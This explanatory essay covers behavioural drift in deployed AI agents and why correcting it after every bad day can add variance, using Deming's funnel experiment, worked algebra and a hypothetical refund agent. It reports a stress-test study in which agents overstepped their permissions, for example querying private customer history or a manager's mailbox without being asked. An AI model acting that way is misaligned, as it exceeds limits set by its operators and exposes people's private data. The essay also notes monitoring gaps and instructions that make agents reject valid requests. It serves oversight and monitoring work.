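# When correcting detected behavioural drift in deployed agents makes things worse

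## What do drift, monitoring and correction mean for a deployed agent?

Behavioural drift is a change in how an AI agent behaves, whether across days and software versions or within one long task. Businesses that run agents look for drift by tracking a few measures, such as how often the agent breaks a rule or turns down a request. When a measure moves, they tend to change the agent's instructions or permissions, or sometimes the underlying model. Whether the change helps depends on why the measure moved. Factory engineers met this problem in the 1920s, and their work led to the field of statistical process control. One of its findings is that if a process is only showing its ordinary ups and downs, adjusting it after each bad result makes the output vary more. Agents differ from machine tools, so how far this finding applies to them needs to be tested.

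### Agents, runs and grades

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over several steps, using tools, with some independence. Researchers define the term differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) screened products for four properties (autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality) instead of choosing a definition. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, which rules out a chatbot that only answers questions.

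Take an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares the request with the refund policy, pays or declines, and writes back. That whole attempt at one task, from start to finish, is a run. Within a run the agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the agent finishes or needs a person. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

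A run produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and which tools it called, and an outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The transcript may not match the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked; the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An operator grades transcripts and outcomes and uses the grades to compute daily figures, such as the share of runs that broke a rule, the share that ended in a refusal, failed tool calls, task success, and perhaps an average score for tone.

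The same Anthropic guide sketches how to grade a refund agent. Code checks that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, and sent a confirmation. A second AI model then uses a written rubric to score whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the actual policy. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it marks down valid behaviour that its author didn't foresee. Model graders can handle open-ended answers, but they are less consistent, and someone has to check them against human judgment. People are the best graders but also the slowest, so at hundreds of runs a day they will probably read only a sample.

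A change in the grader can look like drift because it can change the scores when the agent has stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%. If a similar repair were made halfway through a month, an operator's chart would appear to show a dramatic improvement in the agent.

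Practitioners have little agreed guidance on monitoring drift or correcting it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. Attendees wanted baselines (a period or version to compare later behaviour against) and thresholds for acting on a deviation. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

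### Drift across versions and drift within a run

Drift across days and versions shows up on a chart of daily figures. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes "version drift" from "product drift". In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves the model, for instance its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. When he returned a year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route he used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

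A model version can start behaving differently even if its developer promises not to change it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports this for a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. Between June and August, one component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary matters. A single summary score could have hidden all these changes.

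Drift can also happen within a single run, when an agent starts a task inside its limits and ends up outside them with no update in between. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, but it also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox, without being attacked or told to do so. The paper tests agents on 648 such tasks, each with a permitted route to success and a tempting shortcut, and counts any forbidden tool call as drift. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. This was a stress test, so the rate on ordinary refund requests could be far lower. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks analysed.

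Another concern is that behaviour decays over long stretches of work. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That figure comes from a simulation, so it illustrates the concern but does little to confirm it.

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in a daily figure. If long conversations carry more risk of overstepping than short ones, the agent will break more rules on a day with many long conversations, even though it hasn't changed since the day before.

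### Where drift comes from, and who can correct it

A correction is any change someone makes to an agent in response to a sign of drift. The available corrections depend on the agent's parts. Anthropic's account of trustworthy agents lists four: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Memory and users also belong on the list. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* points out that agents can retain information from one task to the next, so earlier runs may influence later ones. Users' requests also change on their own. For example, a shop's refund agent will get more requests that fall outside the policy after a holiday season.

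| Source of drift | Possible correction | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates a model, or changes how it serves one | Retrain the model or restore the earlier version | The developer. The business can switch to another version on offer, or fine-tune where the developer allows it |
| Someone edits the prompt | Restore the old prompt, write a new instruction, or insert a warning during a run | The business, or the developer for its own products |
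| A tool changes what it returns | Repair the tool or remove the agent's permission to use it | The business or the tool's supplier |
| Memory builds up | Clear it or limit what the agent keeps | Whoever runs the memory system, often the business |
| Users bring different requests | Revise the instructions or send some requests to staff | The business |

Several causes of drift can occur at once. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company made: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a prompt instruction to write less. The bug arrived with a new version and worsened behaviour within long sessions, so it caused drift both between versions and within sessions.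 Anthropic reversed the other two changes and fixed the bug. Its engineers had struggled at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

A business that uses somebody else's model can't make every correction in the table. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The companies behind those models decide when to change them, and Facchini found that notice periods for changes and retirements ranged from none to six months. The business does control the prompt, which is quick and cheap to edit. This is probably why a new instruction is so often the first response, whether or not the prompt contributed to the problem.

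Rewording the prompt may also be too weak to restore an agent's old behaviour after a supplier swaps the model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), AI models reviewed scientific papers. Changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The study covered only one task and a handful of prompts, and a better prompt might do more.

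Corrections also have side effects. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a model that becomes more cautious may give less information, for example, and one that invents fewer facts may refuse more requests. An instruction that stops a refund agent from paying invalid claims may also make it reject valid ones.

Pausing the agent or removing its power to issue payments is containment, a reversible step that limits harm while someone investigates but does not correct the drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) includes fallback, human review and suspension of a feature among the possible responses to an alarm. It treats the monitoring of language models as a problem of statistical process control, which was first developed for manufacturing.

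### Two kinds of variation

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality at the Western Electric Company in the early 1920s, proposed that the variation in every manufacturing process has two components. Quality Magazine's *Defining variability* reports his terms for them as "chance-cause" and "assignable cause" variation. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who brought Shewhart's ideas to managers, called them common causes and special causes, and those names are still used.

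Common-cause variation comes from the normal working of a system. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* gives slight differences in temperature or humidity as factory examples. For the refund agent, common causes include which customers write in, how vaguely they word their requests, and randomness in the model's output, which can lead to different behaviour when the same request is repeated. Special-cause variation comes from a specific event or change outside that normal working. In a factory, this might be a miscalibrated machine or a new raw material. For the agent, it might be a payment tool that starts returning amounts in the wrong currency, or a safety filter that the developer tightened overnight.

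A process that shows only common-cause variation is stable. Engineers also call it "in control", which can mislead, because a stable process can still perform badly. When Cao and colleagues repeated their tests, each model's rate of overstepping varied little, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 57%.

If a stable rate is too high, reacting to individual bad days won't lower it. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation* advises fundamentally changing the system instead. For a refund agent, that could mean rebuilding the payment tool so that it sends no money until an identity check succeeds. The operator would make this change because a 4% rate is too high, regardless of whether the latest day was good or bad.

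Deming described two mistakes in responding to variation, which Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) summarises from his book *Out of the Crisis*. The first is to treat common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. For example, someone blames an ordinary bad day on a particular fault and changes something to fix it. When the process is stable, this is over-adjustment, which Deming called tampering. He demonstrated the damage in an experiment with a funnel and marbles. The second mistake is to dismiss the effect of a special cause as normal variation, which would leave the broken payment tool unrepaired.

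Never reacting avoids false alarms, and reacting to everything avoids missing a real change, but no rule avoids both mistakes. Shewhart's compromise was to compute control limits from the process's past variation and look for a special cause when a point falls outside them. The best compromise depends on how much harm each mistake does. An agent that can send money to strangers may justify more false alarms than a lathe that cuts bolts slightly long.

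### The refund agent's bad day

Suppose the shop's agent completes 500 graded runs a day. Over the past few months, it has broken a rule in an average of 4% of them, or 20 a day, for example by skipping the identity check or paying more than the policy allows. Then one day it breaks a rule in 5.5% of its runs, which is seven or eight more runs than usual.

The operator opens some of the failed transcripts and finds several in which the agent issued the refund before checking identity. The fix seems obvious, so the operator wants to add a line to the prompt telling the agent always to verify identity first.

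There is a case for adding the new line. The agent did break the rules, real money is involved, and if a special cause is at work, tomorrow could be worse. But the transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an average day also has 20 failed runs, and those might have looked the same to the operator. The new line would also apply to every run, including the roughly 95% in which the agent already followed the rules.

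Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, raises the same difficulty about a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Two tests of an unchanged model may give different rates, so the rise means little without knowing how much such tests usually differ. He also asks how large a change the tests could have missed when they show none, a question operators forget more easily.

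The instruction would take a minute to write. The operator has to decide whether to add it today, wait for more days of data, look for something that changed overnight, or leave the prompt alone and rebuild the step that pays out the money.

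## Why does adjusting a stable process make it worse?

If the refund agent's bad day was ordinary variation, the new line in the prompt corrects a fault that doesn't exist. Deming's funnel experiment shows how such corrections make a stable process worse, and a few lines of algebra show by how much.

### The funnel experiment

The apparatus is a funnel on a stand above a sheet of paper with a target on it. The experimenter drops a marble through the funnel, trying to get it to stop as close to the target as possible, and marks where it comes to rest. The marble rattles on its way down and rolls a little after landing, so it stops in a different place each time even if nobody moves the funnel.

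Georgantzas and Orsini report in *Tampering Dynamics* that Deming credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation. *The "Overture" and The Deming Story* (2022), by Neave, who assisted Deming at his London seminars, dates the idea to 1986. A Deming Institute summary credits Deming himself, but Deming's own attribution to Nelson is more authoritative.

After each drop, the experimenter follows one of four rules:

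- Rule 1: leave the funnel over the target.
- Rule 2: from wherever the funnel now stands, move it by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
- Rule 3: put the funnel back over the target, then move it by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
- Rule 4: put the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped.

Rules 2 and 3 sound almost identical, and both give the same funnel position after the first miss. They differ from then on because an experimenter following rule 3 ignores where the funnel was when the marble missed.

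Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* reproduces a worked example from Deming's book *The New Economics*. The example uses 15 drops along a single line, with the target at zero, and applies the same 15 random errors under every rule. The results below follow from Deming's figures.

| Rule | Largest miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: leave the funnel alone | 5 | 7.6 |
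| 2: compensate from the current position | 10 | 20.7 |
| 3: compensate from the target | 16 | 84.7 |
| 4: follow the last result | 7 | 17.8 |

The fifth and sixth drops show how rule 2 goes wrong. Their random errors were +5 and −5, so the marble would have missed by 5 each time if the funnel had been left alone. Under rule 2, the funnel was at −2 for the fifth drop, and the marble stopped at +3. The experimenter therefore moved the funnel three units to the left, to −5. The next error was −5, so the marble stopped at −10.

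### Where the extra variation comes from

Call the funnel's position on drop t fₜ and the random error eₜ. The marble stops at

yₜ = fₜ + eₜ

Suppose the errors average zero, have variance σ², and are independent, so that one drop's error gives no information about the next. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. Under rule 1 the funnel stays at zero, so each result equals that drop's error and the variance of the results is σ².

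Under rule 2 the new position is the old one minus the last result:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − yₜ = fₜ − (fₜ + eₜ) = −eₜ

The old position cancels. The funnel now stands at the last error with its sign reversed, so the next result is

yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

Variances of independent quantities add, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the adjusted drops is 2σ². Moving the funnel can't undo the last error and only carries it into the next drop. In Deming's 15 drops the variance rose 2.7-fold because a +5 happened to come just before a −5. Over a long series the increase would be close to twofold.

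Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation by about 41%, but it can raise the scrap rate by much more. Suppose bolt lengths follow a normal distribution, and a factory scraps any bolt more than two of the original standard deviations from the right length. It scraps about 4.6% of bolts when the operator leaves the machine alone, and about 16% when the operator fully corrects it after every bolt.

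Under rule 3 the funnel's new position is −yₜ, which gives

yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − yₜ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ + eₜ₋₁ − …

Every error stays in this sum, so the variance after t drops, starting from the target, is tσ². The sign of the old result flips every time, so the marble swings more and more widely from side to side. Under Rule 4, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + eₜ₊₁, which is the sum of all the errors so far. Its variance is also tσ², but the sign doesn't flip, so the marble wanders off in a random walk. After 90 drops, the standard deviation under either rule is about 9.5 times that of a single drop.

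The trouble can take a while to show. In course notes on the site of NZOQ, a New Zealand quality organisation, Neave simulates the rules with dice instead of a marble. In a typical run, rule 3 looked no worse than rule 2 for about a dozen results, and in one unusual run it looked tolerable for 40. He asks who would blame wild swings on a 12-year-old policy if results came only once a year. An operator who revises an agent's prompt once a week might need three months to notice. Rule 4 is even harder to spot, because the steps between neighbouring results are about 30% smaller than with an untouched funnel, which can look like an improvement at first.

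An agent's operator could only do something analogous to either of these, since nobody can move a prompt by an exact distance. An operator following rule 3 would keep a master copy of the prompt. Each evening they would start from that copy and add a correction as strong as that day's miss, discarding the previous correction. After a lenient day, the agent gets a strict prompt and rejects too many valid claims, partly because of that strictness. The operator then returns to the master copy and adds a lenient correction large enough to offset the whole excess, including the part caused by the correction they just discarded. Each correction therefore has to offset the previous one as well as new noise.

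An operator follows rule 4 if they pick some of yesterday's transcripts each morning and tell the agent to handle today's requests the same way. Yesterday's small errors then become part of today's standard. Georgantzas and Orsini give a similar example from construction, in which engineers draw each new set of blueprints from the last set, and the drawings gradually stop matching the building.

### The refund agent under nightly correction

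If each of the agent's 500 daily runs independently has a 4% chance of breaking a rule, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. The 5.5% day was 1.7 standard deviations above average. A day that bad or worse happens about one day in twenty even when the underlying rate stays at 4%.

The funnel can miss on either side, so a fair comparison needs an operator who corrects in both directions. Suppose the operator tightens the prompt after a day with many broken rules, and loosens it after a day with few because a strict prompt turns honest customers away. Suppose also that each night's edit follows rule 2, shifting the expected rate by exactly the day's gap from 4%. The standard deviation of the daily rate then rises to 1.24 points, and the share of days at 5.5% or worse rises from about one in twenty to about one in nine.

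The agent still breaks a rule in 4% of its runs on average, though. If the shop's only loss is a fixed amount per broken rule, the nightly edits waste the operator's time but don't increase that loss. More variation costs the shop money if bad days overwhelm the staff who recover wrongful payments, or if strict days drive customers away. In the bolt factory, by contrast, a wider spread always means more scrap.

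Constant correction also makes real trouble harder to see. Engineers often set control limits three standard deviations either side of the average, and estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring results. Under rule 2 those differences have a variance of 6σ², against 2σ² for an untouched process, so the limits are 1.7 times as far apart. For the refund agent, the upper limit would rise from about 6.6% to about 8.6%, so a day at 8% would fall inside the limits instead of raising a clear alarm. Neave similarly observes from his simulations that this kind of over-adjustment is often hard to recognise on a control chart. An operator who computes the limits from the formula for proportions used above would keep the narrower limits, but about one day in thirty would fall outside them, and each would look like a reason for another edit.

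### Smaller corrections and late ones

Most people's instinct is to correct gently. Let the operator remove only a fraction G of each observed error, where G is the gain. Then

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − Gyₜ = (1 − G)fₜ − Geₜ

Once this settles down, the funnel's position has the same variance V from one drop to the next, so V = (1 − G)²V + G²σ². Solving gives V = Gσ²/(2 − G). The marble adds its own σ² on top, for a total of

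2σ² / (2 − G)

At G = 1 this is 2σ², as before. At G = 0.2 it is 1.11σ², an increase of 11%. Gentle correction of a stable process does little harm, but it still does some, and no value of G above zero beats leaving a process alone if it is already on target. (A process that wanders by itself is another matter, and some correction can then help.)

When corrections are too strong, the same formula gives a variance of 4σ² at G = 1.5, and at G = 2 the variance grows without limit. A machinist who turns a dial by half a millimetre knows roughly what will happen to the next part, but an operator who writes "always verify identity first" is guessing how large the effect will be. The operator may therefore intend a small correction and make a very large one.

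Delay makes things worse. If people need a day to grade the transcripts, tonight's edit responds to yesterday's figure:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − Gyₜ₋₁ = fₜ − Gfₜ₋₁ − Geₜ₋₁

The algebra is slightly longer because the new position depends on two earlier ones. Write C for the covariance between neighbouring positions, a measure of how far they move together. Multiplying the equation by fₜ and averaging gives C = V − GC, so C = V/(1 + G). Taking the variance of both sides gives V = V + G²V − 2GC + G²σ². Substituting for C, solving for V and adding the σ² of the current drop gives a total variance of

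σ²[1 + G(1 + G) / ((1 − G)(2 + G))]

The next table compares the two cases and applies them to the refund agent, whose standard deviation is in percentage points.

| Gain | Variance, no delay | Agent's standard deviation | Variance, one day's delay | Agent's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 0.88 | σ² | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1.11σ² | 0.92 | 1.14σ² | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1.01 | 1.60σ² | 1.11 |
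| 0.8 | 1.67σ² | 1.13 | 3.57σ² | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.24 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A one-day delay hardly matters at a gain of 0.2, but at a gain of 1 the process never settles. Suppose the rate is one point too high on Monday and there is no further noise. The operator sees Monday's figure a day late and edits the prompt on Tuesday night, so Wednesday is one point low. On Wednesday night the operator responds to Tuesday's figure, which was on target, so the edit stays and Thursday is also one point low. On Thursday night the operator responds to Wednesday's low figure by restoring the old prompt, and Friday is on target. On Friday night the operator responds to Thursday's low figure by loosening the prompt, which makes Saturday and Sunday one point high. The cycle repeats every six days for ever. In reality, each day's random error starts its own cycle, and the cycles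 add together.

### When operators add fixes and never remove them

Few operators loosen a prompt because the agent behaved unusually well yesterday. They probably add an instruction after a bad day and leave it there. The variance formulas don't cover this one-sided habit, but we can analyse it by counting.

Suppose the operator adds an instruction to the prompt whenever the daily rate is more than one standard deviation above average, which here means above 4.88%. If the rate is normally distributed and the instructions don't affect it, this will happen on about 16% of days. After 90 days the prompt will have about 14 new instructions, all added in response to random variation. Most will seem to have worked, because the next day's rate has an 84% chance of being below 4.88% even if the operator does nothing.

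The operator adds fewer instructions if the instructions do work. If each one lowers the rate by 0.2 percentage points and the trigger stays at 4.88%, bad days become rarer and the operator adds about four instructions in 90 days. But if the operator recalculates the trigger from recent weeks, it falls with the rate and can keep firing on nearly one day in six, however well the agent behaves.

How much harm the additions do depends on their side effects. Suppose each instruction makes the agent turn away 0.5% of the valid requests it would otherwise have accepted. With fourteen of them, the agent would turn away nearly 7% of the shop's valid requests. No single addition would produce a visible jump, and a chart of broken rules would show none of the loss. By then it would also be hard to know which instruction to remove.

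### Deming's cases

Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, describes a trucking company with a one-sided habit of this kind. Its managers sent drivers the same letter after every mistake, such as leaving a carton behind at a pick-up, whether it was the driver's first of the year or the fifteenth. In one year, 150 drivers made 617 mistakes, an average of 4.1 each. Deming calculated that if the mistakes were distributed by chance alone, the upper control limit would be 12 per driver.

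Seven drivers reached or passed that limit, and they made 112 of the mistakes. Drivers within the limit made the other 505, so they received about 82% of the letters. Deming thought these letters demoralising because they blamed drivers for faults in the company's system. But he also found far more drivers with four mistakes or fewer than chance would explain, and he treated those 102 as a separate, extra careful group whose methods might be worth copying. The seven at the top turned out to have hard routes or unusually high mileage, so passing the limit was no reason to call them careless. The paper doesn't measure whether the letters led to more mistakes.

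Another of Deming's examples is a plan to give a monthly prize to whichever of 50 production workers had the fewest defects. Each worker's output was already stable, so the winner would be whoever had been lucky. Deming advised against the plan. He predicted that the other workers would look for what they were doing wrong and change their methods, "the only effect of which would be greater variability, not less". As in rule 2 of the funnel experiment, they would be adjusting a stable process in response to chance variation.

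Neave's notes describe an automatic compensation device at Ford that worked exactly like rule 2. When the engineers took their statistician's advice and left the process alone, the output varied less. Deming also recalled that staff at Western Electric set to work on every fault and "the harder they tried, the worse were the effects". His account comes from decades later and doesn't distinguish over-adjustment from other mistakes in making repairs.

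Deming's remedy for a stable process with poor results was to redesign it. In the funnel experiment, that could mean lowering the funnel or putting a thick cloth under it so that the marble rolls less. In the 1975 paper, he describes a shoe manufacturer whose operators lost hours rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but every operator on every machine had the same trouble, which pointed to a shared cause. A few tests traced it to the cheap thread the owner had been buying, and better thread ended the problem. Rebuilding the refund agent's payment tool would be the same sort of change.

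Hunter, in *The Funnel Experiment with Brian Hwarng*, quotes Hwarng as saying the experiment's purpose is to show the losses from tampering "by theory". If the errors are independent and the experimenter moves the funnel by the amount rule 2 prescribes, the variance must double. Repeating the experiment doesn't make this any more certain, although it does convince people. *Using a Spreadsheet Version of Deming's Funnel Experiment in Quality Management* describes "a small industry" of teaching built around it. The derivation can't establish that a real process has independent errors, or that real operators respond to every result. Deming's cases do show managers and machines responding to every result, but he picked them to make an argument, and they rarely come with before-and-after figures. They make over-adjustment a plausible risk for people who run agents, but they can't show how often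 it happens or how much harm it does.

Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, measured the effect in a classroom experiment where three student volunteers launched a ball from a catapult. When they left the settings alone, the control limits for the distance were 11.1 inches apart. When they could adjust the catapult after each launch to hit a target of 80 inches, the limits were 28.1 inches apart. Full correction under rule 2 should widen limits of this type by a factor of only 1.7, but the students' limits widened by a factor of 2.5. The students could change the rubber band, the elevation and the ball's seat without knowing exactly what each change would do, so they may well have over-corrected, as an operator editing a prompt might. Chance could also account for part of the gap, because the experiment had one small team and a short series of launches.

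In the final round, the students stopped aiming at the target. They held the catapult steady, released it the same way every time and watched the area where the ball would land. The limits narrowed to 8.9 inches, slightly narrower than at the start, though practice may have helped.

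## When does adjustment help?

In Deming's experiment, the funnel stays where the experimenter puts it, but a chemical reactor's output wanders off target unless someone adjusts it, because its raw materials change and residue collects in it. The chemical engineer John MacGregor raised this objection in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (1990). He accepts that controlling a process can increase its variance in the situation Deming described. But he writes that this situation is uncommon in the continuous-process industries, where engineers have controlled processes actively and with excellent results for decades.

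### A process that wanders

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. The target viscosity was 100 units, and staff could adjust a batch's viscosity by changing the amount of catalyst from the usual 50 gallons. They couldn't completely empty a reactor between batches, and the plant reused its solvents, so some of each batch's chemistry carried over to the next. If one batch had low viscosity, the next probably would too.

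The engineers reconstructed what would have happened to 106 batches from 1988 under different policies. With the catalyst fixed at 50 gallons, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) would have been 6.0 units. The plant's skilled operators had achieved 4.15 by adjusting the catalyst. A simple formula would have achieved 2.96. It set each batch's departure from 50 gallons at 80% of the previous batch's departure, minus 0.4 gallons for every unit by which the last viscosity was too high. After the plant adopted the formula, along with a chart to monitor the results, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%. Staff gave the new system much of the credit, though other engineering work was going on at the same time.

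Even this formula could hide a real fault. Vander Wiel and colleagues calculate that if the underlying viscosity jumped to a new level, their formula would cancel about three quarters of the jump, leaving a quarter visible in the product. The monitoring chart was meant to detect that quarter. Using it, the plant found a faulty catalyst valve and a heating problem, both of which adjustment alone would have kept hiding.

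### How much of each shock persists

Deming's funnel and the polymer reactor can both fit into one model. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013) summarises the version that the statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño used. Let zₜ be the result that would occur on day t if nobody ever made an adjustment, μₜ the underlying level, and eₜ the day's random shock, with variance σ² as before. Then

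zₜ = μₜ + eₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + λeₜ

A fraction λ of each shock stays in the process permanently, and the rest disappears the next day. The level never moves when λ = 0, as with the funnel, and the process is a random walk when λ = 1. If the process starts on target and nobody adjusts it, its variance on day t is σ²[1 + (t − 1)λ²], which grows without limit for any λ above zero.

Now let an operator remove a fraction G of each observed miss. The correction in place on day t is fₜ, and the result is yₜ = fₜ + μₜ + eₜ. Write mₜ for fₜ + μₜ, the amount by which the process is truly off target before that day's shock arrives. Since fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − Gyₜ,

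mₜ₊₁ = (1 − G)mₜ + (λ − G)eₜ

Once this settles down, mₜ has a constant variance V, so V = (1 − G)²V + (λ − G)²σ². Solving for V and adding the σ² of the day's own shock gives a total variance of

σ²[1 + (λ − G)² / (G(2 − G))]

If λ = 0, this reduces to 2σ²/(2 − G), the formula for the funnel. If G = λ, the second term is zero and the variance is σ², the lowest possible, because nobody can predict new shocks. At that gain, the operator removes exactly the part of each shock that would have persisted.

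| Gain | Variance if λ = 0 | Variance if λ = 0.2 | Variance if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05σ² | 1.05σ² | 1.84σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.11σ² | σ² | 1.25σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1.12σ² | σ² |
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.64σ² | 1.25σ² |

When λ = 0.2, full correction gives a variance of 1.64σ², compared with σ² for a gain of 0.2. Without correction, the variance reaches 1.64σ² on day 17 and keeps rising, to 4.56σ² by day 90, so even full correction is eventually better than none.

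The table also suggests correcting gently when λ is unknown, provided the operator can actually deliver a gain of 0.2. That gain leaves the variance 11% above the minimum if the process is stable, and 25% above it if half of each shock persists. Doing nothing is best in the first case but disastrous in the second.

The model can't hold forever when the measure is a rate, because the share of runs in which a refund agent breaks rules must stay between 0% and 100%. But it describes a few weeks or months reasonably well.

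### Adjusting only when the error is large

So far the operator has adjusted every night at no cost. Box and Kramer (1992), in *Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment*, stress that arguments about monitoring and adjustment often rest on unstated assumptions, and costs are among the things people leave out. Their technical report *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) uses simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, how the process responds to changes, and the costs.

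If each adjustment has a fixed cost, the best policy is to leave the process alone until it is probably well off target. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) traces this result to work on machine tools that Box and Gwilym Jenkins published in 1963. The operator forecasts tomorrow's deviation from target and adjusts only if the forecast falls outside a band around zero, called a dead band. The adjustment then corrects the whole forecast deviation at once. A chart of this policy looks like a control chart, but its limits come from weighing the cost of adjusting against the cost of being off target. Box and Luceño call the method bounded adjustment in their book *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment*.

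The forecast is a weighted average of the latest result, with weight λ, and the previous forecast, with weight 1 − λ. Suppose λ = 0.2 for the refund agent, the forecast is 4%, and the operator sets a dead zone of one percentage point either side. The 5.5% day raises the forecast only to 4.3%, so the operator leaves the prompt unchanged. The forecast would pass 5% only after five such days in a row. Under this policy the operator would edit the prompt about once every 40 days, and the variance would be about 25% above the minimum that nightly editing could achieve.

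The dead zone also protects an operator who is wrong about λ. If the agent's rate is really stable, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the limits are more than three standard deviations away and ordinary variation will hardly ever trigger an edit.

According to Del Castillo and Göb, Jensen and Vardeman showed in 1993 that a policy resembling a dead band is best even when adjusting costs nothing, if the adjustments themselves contain errors. Edits to an agent contain such errors when the operator has to guess their effect. Crowder found that the limits should widen towards the end of a production run, because an adjustment then has little time left to be of benefit. For the same reason, an operator whose supplier will retire the model in two weeks could tolerate a larger deviation.

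### Does an agent wander?

An operator with daily figures can roughly estimate λ by comparing how much near and distant days differ over a period in which nobody edited anything. If λ = 0, two days a month apart differ by no more, on average, than two neighbouring days. If λ = 0.2, the variance of the difference grows from 1.64σ² at one day apart to 2.80σ² at thirty. A supplier's switch to a new model would distort this check, because it is a special cause that moves the level in one step. An agent's memory of earlier runs is probably its closest equivalent to residue in a reactor.

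Researchers have studied persistence more closely within long runs and conversations, where their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. They had three small or medium-sized open models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations, and measured at each turn how far each model's predicted words diverged from those of GPT-4.1. A second task asked models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while new instructions conflicted with those rules. Over eight to ten turns, divergence fluctuated around a steady level. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. Average scores for the replies, which another AI model graded out of five, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

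Dongre and colleagues also compared each turn's divergence with the change that followed. High values tended to be followed by falls, which they interpret as a restoring force. For models without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But a stable process, in which each turn is an independent draw around a fixed average, also produces a slope of −1, because an unusually high value is followed, on average, by a drop all the way back to that average. These conversations therefore look like the funnel, with λ near zero. The fits are rough, however. One slope with reminders, −2.44, would imply swings that grow at every turn, and the estimated steady level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

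The reminders' benefit is compatible with a λ near zero, because the researchers inserted them at fixed turns, whatever the model had just done. The reminders changed the process itself, as a thick cloth under the funnel does, instead of correcting individual random errors. Warnings that a monitor triggers during a task are different because they depend on what the model has just done.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's position between its usual assistant character and other characters depends mostly on the latest user message and less on its previous position. The paper identifies a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. Models stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, and moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones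 about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction. But users' messages depend on the earlier conversation, so a customer who pleads harder at every turn could still produce a steady drift in the replies.

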